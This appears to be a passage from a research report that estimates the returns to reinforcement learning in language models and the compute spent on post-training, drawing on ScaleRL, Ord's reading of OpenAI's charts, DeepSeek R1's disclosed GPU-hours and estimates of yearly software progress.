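Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts and how to scale the rewards, mainly affected speed. Generating new attempts on some chips while others were still updating the model made training much faster by reducing idle time. Like Olmo 3's fourfold speed-up, this may save GPU-hours without saving many FLOP.

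Whether a choice changes the ceiling or only the speed of learning depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team undid one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL, every variant ended within 2 points of the same ceiling, including those without the extra precision or the new loss function. Going back to the old loss function only slowed learning, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77. The extra precision had added 9 points in the baseline but barely changed the ceiling in ScaleRL, although it still helped Scout. The paper's summary lists the scheduling of attempts and updates among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that move the ceiling.

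### Reading an efficiency gain from two curves

Rearranging the sigmoid gives the compute a method needs to reach a pass rate of R:

C(R) = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

The RL efficiency gain of a new method over an old one is the old method's C(R) divided by the new method's. If the two curves differ only in C_mid, the gain is the same at every pass rate.

Two published runs come close to this. ScaleRL has a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours with batches of 768 and 2,818 with batches of 512, and the ceilings are half a point apart. If we treat the ceilings as equal, the larger batch is 2,818 / 2,542, or 1.11, times as efficient at the halfway point. B also differs slightly, so this factor rises to 1.22 by the time the model has made 90% of the possible gain. The larger batch is therefore roughly 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient.

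This kind of summary isn't possible for the two limits on answer length because their ceilings differ. The table uses the published constants and a starting pass rate of 30%, which is an assumption because the paper's table of constants omits that rate. Assuming 40% instead hardly changes the last column.

| Pass rate | GPU-hours with the 14,000-token limit | GPU-hours with the 32,000-token limit | Compute needed with the longer limit, relative to the shorter |
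|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2,500 | 9,800 | 4.0 times |
| 55% | 5,300 | 18,800 | 3.5 times |
| 60% | 14,900 | 30,800 | 2.1 times |
| 62% | Never reaches it | 43,400 | No ratio exists |

The curves for the two limits cross just below 61%, and only the longer limit can reach targets above that point. A comparison at 45% alone would suggest that the longer limit wastes three-quarters of the compute. The factor is also very uncertain near a ceiling. If the true ceiling with the shorter limit were 59% instead of 61%, which is within the team's margin of error, that run would never reach 60%.

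Khatri and colleagues advise developers to choose the method with the higher performance ceiling first and consider speed second. This makes sense for building models but is awkward for measuring software progress, which the field expresses as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. When a new method raises the ceiling, this factor can be calculated only for scores the old method could also reach, and it may be below 1 for most of them.

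### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Khatri and colleagues studied models much smaller than the leading ones. For OpenAI's reasoning models, the best public evidence is a pair of charts from the launch of o1. Toby Ord used them in October 2025 to estimate the returns to RL. One chart plots o1's score on the AIME maths exam against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judges that both are logarithmic and cover almost exactly a factor of 100.

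On the inference chart, 100 times as much compute takes the score from about 20% to 80%. On the RL chart, it takes the score from about 33% to 66%, so the line is roughly half as steep. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would need twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general,

increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²

A chart from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% over about four orders of magnitude of RL compute, the last of them from o3's training. Ord also finds that o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3, which had about 10 times as much RL. This fits the rule, since 3² is about 10.

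Ord then combines the rule with the earlier estimate that 100 times as much training compute is equivalent to 1,000 times as much inference compute. The rule squares the 1,000, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Ord argues that RL delivered large gains for little added compute only because developers started from so little of it. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

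The figure of 10,000 depends on the curve fitted to the scores. For the rise from 20% to 80%, a straight line through the two scores Ord reads from the o1 chart gives an increase in RL compute of about 4,300 times, while a sigmoid gives about 11,000. The o3 chart gives 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 with a sigmoid. These results are close enough to support the rough size of the estimate, as long as Ord has read the axes correctly. If the o1 chart covered a factor of 10 in compute instead of 100, its scores would imply that RL needs only about a hundredfold increase, the same as inference.

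The charts also don't hold everything else fixed. The o3 chart joins results from two models, and OpenAI may have improved its RL method between them. In that case, part of the rise came from the better method, and extra compute alone improved performance even less than Ord estimates. Models also tend to write longer answers as RL continues, so some of the gain in the RL chart probably comes from extra inference compute.

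The single runs in Khatri and colleagues' study look much more favourable, with most of the gain coming over a tenfold increase in compute, but each run then levels off. A developer who repeatedly raises the level at which performance plateaus, with larger batches, longer answers or better base models, could see slower gains that continue over a much wider range of compute. OpenAI's charts may show something like this, though nobody outside the company can check.

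### Objections to the estimate

One reply to Ord argues that inference compute is the wrong measure because a model's score levels off as inference compute grows, and RL can raise the score at which it levels off. If so, no amount of extra inference would let a version of Grok 4 with almost no RL match the finished model, and the rule of squares would fail, as the ratio does in the table above. Ord agrees that RL lets models make good use of longer answers, but his main concern is their running cost.

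Ord linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long and earn only a single score. Another reply is that needing 10,000 times as much compute at every stage would shift the curve to the right without making it less steep. The curve becomes less steep only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Longer answers could have this effect. In one chart of DeepSeek's R1 model, the average answer grew steadily from 500 tokens to about 9,000 during RL. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. Ord accepts that this could explain part of the poor returns.

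Running short of good problems could also flatten the curve, because the model starts to overfit the ones it has. Developers can fix this by spending more on data. The reply's rough guess is therefore that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with Ord's 1,000,000. This guess is no better supported than Ord's figure, but the two show how much the conversion depends on the exponent. A 1,000-fold increase in RL compute would be worth a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute under Ord's rule and a 32- to 100-fold increase under the reply's.

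Other commenters object that some skills, such as carrying out particular kinds of task, can't be learned from ordinary text, so no amount of pre-training is equivalent to reinforcement learning for those skills.

### Does the curve level off?

Ord's rule assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly the same amount in the middle of the scale, whereas Khatri and colleagues' curve bends towards a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both shapes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

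Over the first 200 steps, a straight line and a sigmoid fitted almost equally well. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also report that Meta found a straight-line trend in its Muse Spark model's scores on the training problems.

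With Khatri and colleagues' constants and a starting pass rate of 30%, the sigmoid ScaleRL curve passes through about 52% at 4,000 GPU-hours and 58% at 8,000. A straight line through these two points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, reaches 78% at 80,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid reaches only 61%. Someone with data from a short run could therefore expect another tenfold increase in compute to add either 20 points or 3, depending on which shape they assume.

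The way researchers score a model can also affect how regular its progress looks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to extrapolate. The team then compared agents in pairs on the same game levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held up to 100 times the compute used in most of the smaller experiments. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times as much compute as another would beat it on about 80% of levels. However, the Elo trend did not reveal that, over part of the compute range in Craftax, the best network size stopped growing. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

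### Gains that grow with scale

How much a better method helps can also depend on scale, as it does for the transformer in pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where those gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce them by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

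Two changes whose benefit grows with compute explain most of the rest. The larger was the move from LSTMs to transformers, for which they extrapolate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that introduced it. They put its gain at 3.7-fold at 2023 levels. The two 2023 gains multiply to about 1,300, out of a total of 3,360, or 88% on a logarithmic scale.

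The largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the data. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following the older advice on model size. Still, the experiments show directly that the transformer's advantage increased with scale.

### Do larger models gain more from RL?

RL may behave similarly, because a weak model rarely produces a correct attempt for training to reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was practical to repeat every stage of training many times. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of possible moves that served as reasoning, and ran RL on chess puzzles. The RL experiments covered 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, with four model sizes from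 20 million to 680 million parameters.

Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to scores against the logarithm of RL compute. Models with better pre-training scored higher after the same amount of RL, and their scores rose more with each tenfold increase in RL compute. The size of this gain depended mainly on the amount of pre-training data and less on model size.

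The best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL also changed with scale. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A projection across model sizes gives a share of about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. RL therefore became more valuable relative to pre-training, as one would expect of a scale-dependent innovation. These results are for a model's first attempt at a puzzle. When each model got 16 attempts per puzzle, RL added little to the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

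Even the projection stops at 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the pre-training compute of Olmo 3 32B. Shen and colleagues also found, in maths, that longer pre-training led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it. Their language model was still small, at one billion parameters, and they saved it at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cover larger ones. They ran RL on maths problems with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. If L is the share of test problems a model gets wrong, their formula is

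log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the speed of learning. A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the maximum speed K_max, and one with nine times as many learns at 90% of it. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage began to level off beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one for the same compute because it could complete more training steps.

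A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The evidence covers only one RL algorithm and mostly one subject. Training on maths barely helped with code or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

These studies suggest that the gains from RL depend on scale, especially in small models. Tan and colleagues' results make it doubtful that these gains keep growing with scale, as the transformer's advantage appears to. But their models differ in size, and Shen and colleagues found that the amount of pre-training data mattered more than model size. Models pre-trained on more data might therefore keep gaining from RL even if larger ones don't.

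Outsiders comparing releases can mistake a better base model for a better RL method. With Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe, Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. An outsider who saw the scores and the RL compute, but didn't know the base model had changed, would report a sixfold gain in RL efficiency.

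## What is publicly known about the compute used in post-training?

AI developers rarely disclose how much RL compute a model used. The best-documented exception is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first R1 paper left out the RL compute, so outsiders estimated it. DeepSeek later published enough detail to show that the estimate was far too high. The public evidence is weaker for OpenAI's models and most other frontier models, such as a chart without numbers or a guess at the total cost.

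### Estimating R1's compute from outside

RL uses compute in two ways. The model writes attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter. Training then adjusts the model using those attempts, which takes about 6 FLOP, as in pre-training. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. If the model trains once on everything it writes, then

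RL compute = (2 + 6) × active parameters × tokens

The hard part is finding the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated it for the main RL run like this:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens = about 2 trillion tokens

Multiplying by 8 and by 37 billion gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By this estimate, RL used nearly 20% as much compute as pre-training.

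Epoch AI reached the factor of 8 in a slightly different way. DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism uses an unusual amount of compute, so at this answer length, generating each token takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 2. The estimate adds another 4 for computing gradients, assuming that training doesn't repeat the forward pass already done during generation.

Epoch AI took the number of steps and the average length from charts in DeepSeek's paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch borrowed both from an earlier DeepSeek project. Epoch called this the biggest source of uncertainty and suggested the true number of questions could easily be half as large. It estimated that the run cost about $1 million, assuming the chips were as busy during RL as during pre-training.

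### What DeepSeek later disclosed

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplementary material revealed the training cost for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down by stage, in hours on Nvidia's H800 chip:

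| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Outsiders had estimated that the R1-Zero run cost $1 million, which was about 5 times too high. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1's post-training therefore took 5.5% as many GPU-hours, and R1-Zero alone took 3.8%.

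The error in the number of answers was much larger. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but R1-Zero's training used 512, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of the assumed total. If the answers averaged between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the model generated 21 to 53 billion tokens. The same formula gives 0.6 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% to 0.5% of pre-training. Even if every answer had been as long as the settings allowed, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of the original estimate.

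The cost estimate was closer because a second error partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI had assumed that RL would use the chips at about 23% of their peak speed, the same as pre-training. The revised FLOP figure is only 1% to 4% of what the chips could have done at peak speed in 101,000 hours. In its original analysis, Epoch AI had considered a figure of about 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic.

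One plausible reason for such low utilisation is that the chips spent much of the time waiting for the longest answers to finish. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of about 198 hours, or 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 answers, which were used for 16 training steps. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed of DeepSeek's public service when R1 came out, an answer of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes. Most answers would finish much sooner and leave part of the hardware idle.

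RL for R1-Zero thus used nearly 20% as much compute as pre-training according to the first estimate, but only 3.8% measured in GPU-hours and probably less than 1% measured in FLOP, so a share of compute is hard to interpret unless its unit is clear.

Before DeepSeek's disclosure, Epoch AI used the original estimate for R1 as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1, because R1 and o1 had similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI also relied on it to count R1 as one of two models with more than 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training. Based on the disclosed settings, R1's reasoning training almost certainly used less than that.

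### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's post-training appears to have grown quickly relative to its pre-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, or 0.2% of the pre-training figure. This rose to 5.5% with R1, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

DeepSeek gives the last figure only as a share. If "pre-training" means the original DeepSeek-V3 run, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as for R1. But DeepSeek also trained the base model on another 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a method that handles long texts with less compute. At the original run's speed, this would take about 170,000 GPU-hours. Including it raises the 10% threshold to at least 283,000 GPU-hours.

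It is also unclear which post-training runs the budget covers. The company first used RL to train specialist models in six areas, including maths, programming and web search. It then trained the final model on the specialists' answers, followed by more RL. The specialists were needed to produce DeepSeek-V3.2, but a budget for the final model alone might leave out their training.

DeepSeek's summary of the newer V4 models gives enough information to estimate pre-training compute, but not post-training compute. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which takes at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The summary describes only the stages of post-training, in which DeepSeek trains separate experts with fine-tuning and RL and then combines their abilities in a single model.

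### Other models with published details

Epoch AI found useful figures for two other reasoning models. One is Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model for which Nvidia reports using 140,000 H100 GPU-hours in the RL stage. That is less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pre-train the Llama model that Nvidia started from.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less RL compute. Its RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, a length Epoch AI estimated by eye from a graph, the model generated about 460 million tokens and RL took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pre-training. Epoch AI counted 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out the compute for generating the attempts. Including it would add a third, and the total would still be below 0.01% of pre-training.

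Both models learned from the answers of other reasoning models before RL began. Llama-Nemotron Ultra used data from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their low RL compute therefore doesn't show that a developer could build the first reasoning model with as little compute.

The extra RL behind Olmo 3.1 Think ran for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than DeepSeek reported for all of R1-Zero's RL, although Olmo's base model took only about a third as much compute to pre-train as R1-Zero's. The chips differ, so the GPU-hours aren't exactly comparable, but the amount of RL can't be inferred from the size of the pre-training run.

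### What is known about closed models

The main public number for OpenAI's reasoning models is the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, shown in the o3 launch chart that Ord used. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured, but Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly covered only reasoning training. If it covered all training compute, the weakest version of o1 on the chart would have had far too little training to score about 25% on AIME.

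The starting amount can't be worked out from a tenfold increase alone. o3's reasoning training would have taken 10²³ FLOP if o1's took 10²², or 10²⁵ if o1's took 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 isn't enough to determine which is closer, since OpenAI may have used a larger model or a more or less efficient method.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. He said spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to scale up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the smaller amounts referred to real models or were examples. Those amounts are consistent with DeepSeek's later figures, but Amodei may have known little about other companies' spending.

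There is no comparable public figure for GPT-5's post-training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Before reasoning models, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

The same analysis uses rough dollar amounts to show how this could change. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training might give similar performance. Post-training's share of the total would rise from 1% to 9%, even though spending on it stayed the same. These amounts are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI's accounts.

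Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. This estimate combines pre-training and post-training, so the amount spent on RL can't be worked out from it.

The table lists the known cases. "Disclosed" means the developer published the figure or the inputs needed to calculate it. "Claimed" means the developer stated a share but not the underlying amount. "Inferred" means outsiders estimated the figure.

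| Model | What is known | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | RL took 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of GPT-3's pre-training | Disclosed | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, 0.2% of pre-training | Disclosed | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours, including R1-Zero, 5.5% of pre-training | Disclosed | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget above 10% of pre-training cost | Claimed | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
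| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours of RL, under 1% of pre-training FLOP | Hours disclosed, share inferred | Epoch AI, from Nvidia |
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL, under 0.01% of pre-training | Inferred from disclosed settings | Epoch AI |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | About 113,000 GPU-hours for the RL extension alone | Disclosed | Ettinger and colleagues |
| o1 to o3 | Tenfold increase, probably in reasoning training | Inferred from OpenAI's chart | Epoch AI |
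| GPT-5 | Less total training compute than GPT-4.5, split unknown | Inferred | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | About $500 million for all training, split unknown | Inferred | Epoch AI |

### Converting money and GPU-hours to FLOP

Most of the disclosed figures are in GPU-hours or dollars, while measures of software progress use FLOP. The conversion is

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

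Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. When compute is estimated from a dollar cost, the first step is to divide that cost by the price of a GPU-hour, which gives the number of GPU-hours.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5% to 20% for RL. They expect utilisation to be lower for RL because much of the time goes to generating answers, which uses chips less fully than training does. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

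Suppose a developer reveals that an RL run on H800 chips cost $1 million. At $3 per chip-hour and 5% utilisation, the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation, it used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. These estimates differ by a factor of 8, though the extremes of price and utilisation are unlikely to occur together.

Even the assumed range for RL is unclear. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 10%. With the appendix's figures, $1 million could correspond to between 1 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. R1-Zero's settings imply 1% to 4%, which fits the appendix better, but this comes from a single run early in the development of reasoning models.

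Converting GPU-hours to FLOP also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia used 8-bit numbers to generate attempts for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and 16-bit numbers to update the model, so neither peak speed applies to the whole run. Epoch AI used the 16-bit speed and a utilisation of 30% to estimate that 140,000 GPU-hours came to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 5% utilisation, the same hours would come to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

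A share of cost can therefore differ greatly from a share of FLOP:

share of FLOP = share of cost × (RL utilisation / pre-training utilisation)

If post-training costs 10% as much as pre-training, as with DeepSeek-V3.2, and most of it is RL, it could use anywhere from 1.4% to 13% as many FLOP, based on the ranges in the main text and assuming the same chips and prices for both stages. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2's share of cost with another model's estimated share of FLOP could therefore suggest that one developer relied much more on RL when both had used it equally.

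### What the totals leave out

A simple token count can miss attempts that the model writes but never trains on. Allowing for these gives

RL compute = active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens used in training)

If a developer generates four attempts for every one it trains on, each training token takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per active parameter, instead of the 8 it would take if every attempt were used. To make fine-tuning data for R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, discarding many and leaving about 600,000 reasoning examples. An estimate based only on the size of the finished dataset would omit the compute used to generate the rejected answers.

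Some of the answers a model generates during RL teach it nothing, even when the developer keeps them. R1's RL method scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. Generating these answers takes as much compute as generating any others.

RL also uses compute to run models other than the one being trained. DeepSeek compared R1 with an earlier copy of itself during RL to keep it from changing too much. Running the copy on every token adds about 2 FLOP per active parameter, raising the total from the usual 8 to about 10. Scoring every answer with a reward model of the same size would add roughly another 2. DeepSeek used reward models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, so they added less compute there.

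*DeepSeek-R1* also describes training two reward models, one on 66,000 pairs of answers and the other on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. The paper's cost table has no separate entry for this training. The table also covers only H800 chips, although DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips.

The compute behind synthetic data is harder to assign to a single model. DeepSeek-V3's figure of 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training is small partly because it excludes the training of the R1-series models that V3 learned from. R1 started from V3's base model and reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. Adding the full training compute of every model that supplied data would therefore count some compute twice, but excluding all of it makes distillation appear to need almost no compute.

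DeepSeek included R1-Zero in R1's post-training compute because it was a step towards the final model. Without it, the total falls from 147,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours, or from 5.5% to 1.7% of pre-training compute. A developer that counted only the runs that directly produced the released model could report the lower figure without saying anything false.

### Research compute and final runs

Failed runs and experiments can use far more compute than the run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

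| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent about $3 to $9 on other work, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released, for every dollar they spent on final runs. The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from company filings, but the final-run costs for all three companies are estimates. Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of released models to dollars, so their results depend on uncertain assumptions about utilisation and price. They also matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, because the research comes before the release.

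MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share of spending on final runs from 22.6% to about 12%. The true share without them would be higher, because the spending total still includes research on those models.

OpenAI's total also depends on an assumed amortization period. In 2024 the company reportedly spent $3 billion on training models and recorded $1 billion in "research compute amortization", an accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the cost of the research equipment at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. With four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7% of it.

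These are shares of spending. Final runs could make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs due to failed jobs, debugging and waiting time. Final runs could still be a minority of FLOP, since the gap in spending is large.

Although the comparison doesn't separate post-training from pre-training, it suggests that the final RL run can be a poor guide to the resources used to develop a post-training method. Epoch AI points out that developers may need many parallel experiments to find useful problems and reward models.

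Suppose the final runs take 100 units of compute for pre-training and 10 for post-training, while experiments take another 300 and 200. Post-training then accounts for 9% of the final runs but 34% of the whole programme. The 9% covers only the compute needed to produce the model once the recipe is known, while the 34% also includes the compute used to find the recipe.

### Why developers withhold the figures

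Competition is the most likely reason for secrecy. Denain and Wu explain that companies behind the frontier can save money on experiments by learning which methods worked for the leaders. A rival could use a detailed breakdown of RL compute to learn how much to budget and whether a larger run had been worthwhile. If it knew the answer lengths and the number of attempts, it could find good settings with fewer trials.

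Developers can also choose to disclose the numbers that help their case. DeepSeek published R1's low cost, and later emphasised V3.2's large post-training budget as a reason for its performance. Both disclosures are useful, but the post-training runs that companies report or outsiders know about are not a random sample.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows how much even a relatively open developer can leave out. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek no point for the compute in its final training run, because DeepSeek had published GPU-hours instead of FLOP, and no point for total compute including experiments. DeepSeek did get points for hardware, training time and how it divided compute between stages.

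The last of these is the most useful for studying post-training. A developer could answer both questions about the amount of compute by publishing two totals, one with experiments and one without, but outsiders would still not know how much of either total went to RL.

Laws can count post-training compute without requiring developers to publish it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its explanatory text includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. Developers must document their compute for regulators but don't have to publish it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and explicitly includes fine-tuning and RL, but the transparency reports it requires don't have to state the amount. If outsiders learn that a model has passed either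 threshold, they therefore know a minimum for its total compute but not how that compute was divided between stages.

Financial filings may reveal more about spending. MiniMax's and Z.ai's figures became public because the companies were selling shares, and Denain and Wu expected similar information if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic did the same. A single line item for R&D compute would improve estimates of total spending, but working out the FLOP used in post-training would also require a breakdown of that spending by stage and data on chip utilisation.

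## How fast is software progress each year, and how much of it is post-training?

Developers disclose little about post-training compute, but researchers have estimated how fast AI software improves as a whole. Most compare models' scores with pre-training compute, which is easier to estimate. Their central estimates run from 3-fold to nearly 60-fold a year. The main published figure for post-training alone is 3-fold a year. It comes from Anthropic, which called it an informal estimate.

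### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed capability

The simpler method follows the least training compute that has reached some fixed level of capability. If one model reaches the level with compute C₁, and another reaches it t years later with C₂, then

yearly rate = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)

Suppose the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁴ FLOP, and eight months later another model reaches it with 10²³. The compute needed has fallen 10-fold in two-thirds of a year, so the rate of catch-up progress is about 32-fold a year. If several models have set records for reaching the score with the least compute, researchers fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date and take the rate from its slope.

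Ho and colleagues used this method in 2025 to check their main estimate. They grouped models into ranges 0.3 units wide on their capability scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. In each range, they started with the first model whose compute was known, added each later model that used less compute than all those before it, and fitted a line if they had at least three models. Ten overlapping ranges gave yearly rates of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The median is 10, but the rate is 3 in the range 0.9–1.2 and 400 in the range 1.2–1.5. They consider the method unreliable with so little data.

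They also reversed the method and measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of compute. The median was about 0.4 units a year. With their main estimate of the return to compute (k = 0.168), this is equivalent to exp(0.4 / 0.168), or about 11-fold a year, so the two versions roughly agree.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher tracked compute in the same way for models released since 2023. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the median rate was 16-fold a year, though one capability level gave 30,000-fold. A weighted average of the same results is nearly 60-fold, because a few very steep trend lines raise it. Scher's own judgement, based also on earlier studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

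### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other method assumes a formula that relates capability to compute and time, and estimates its constants from many models at once. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues uses their formula capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. If b, the quality of the software, rises by Δb in a year, then

yearly rate = exp(Δb / k)

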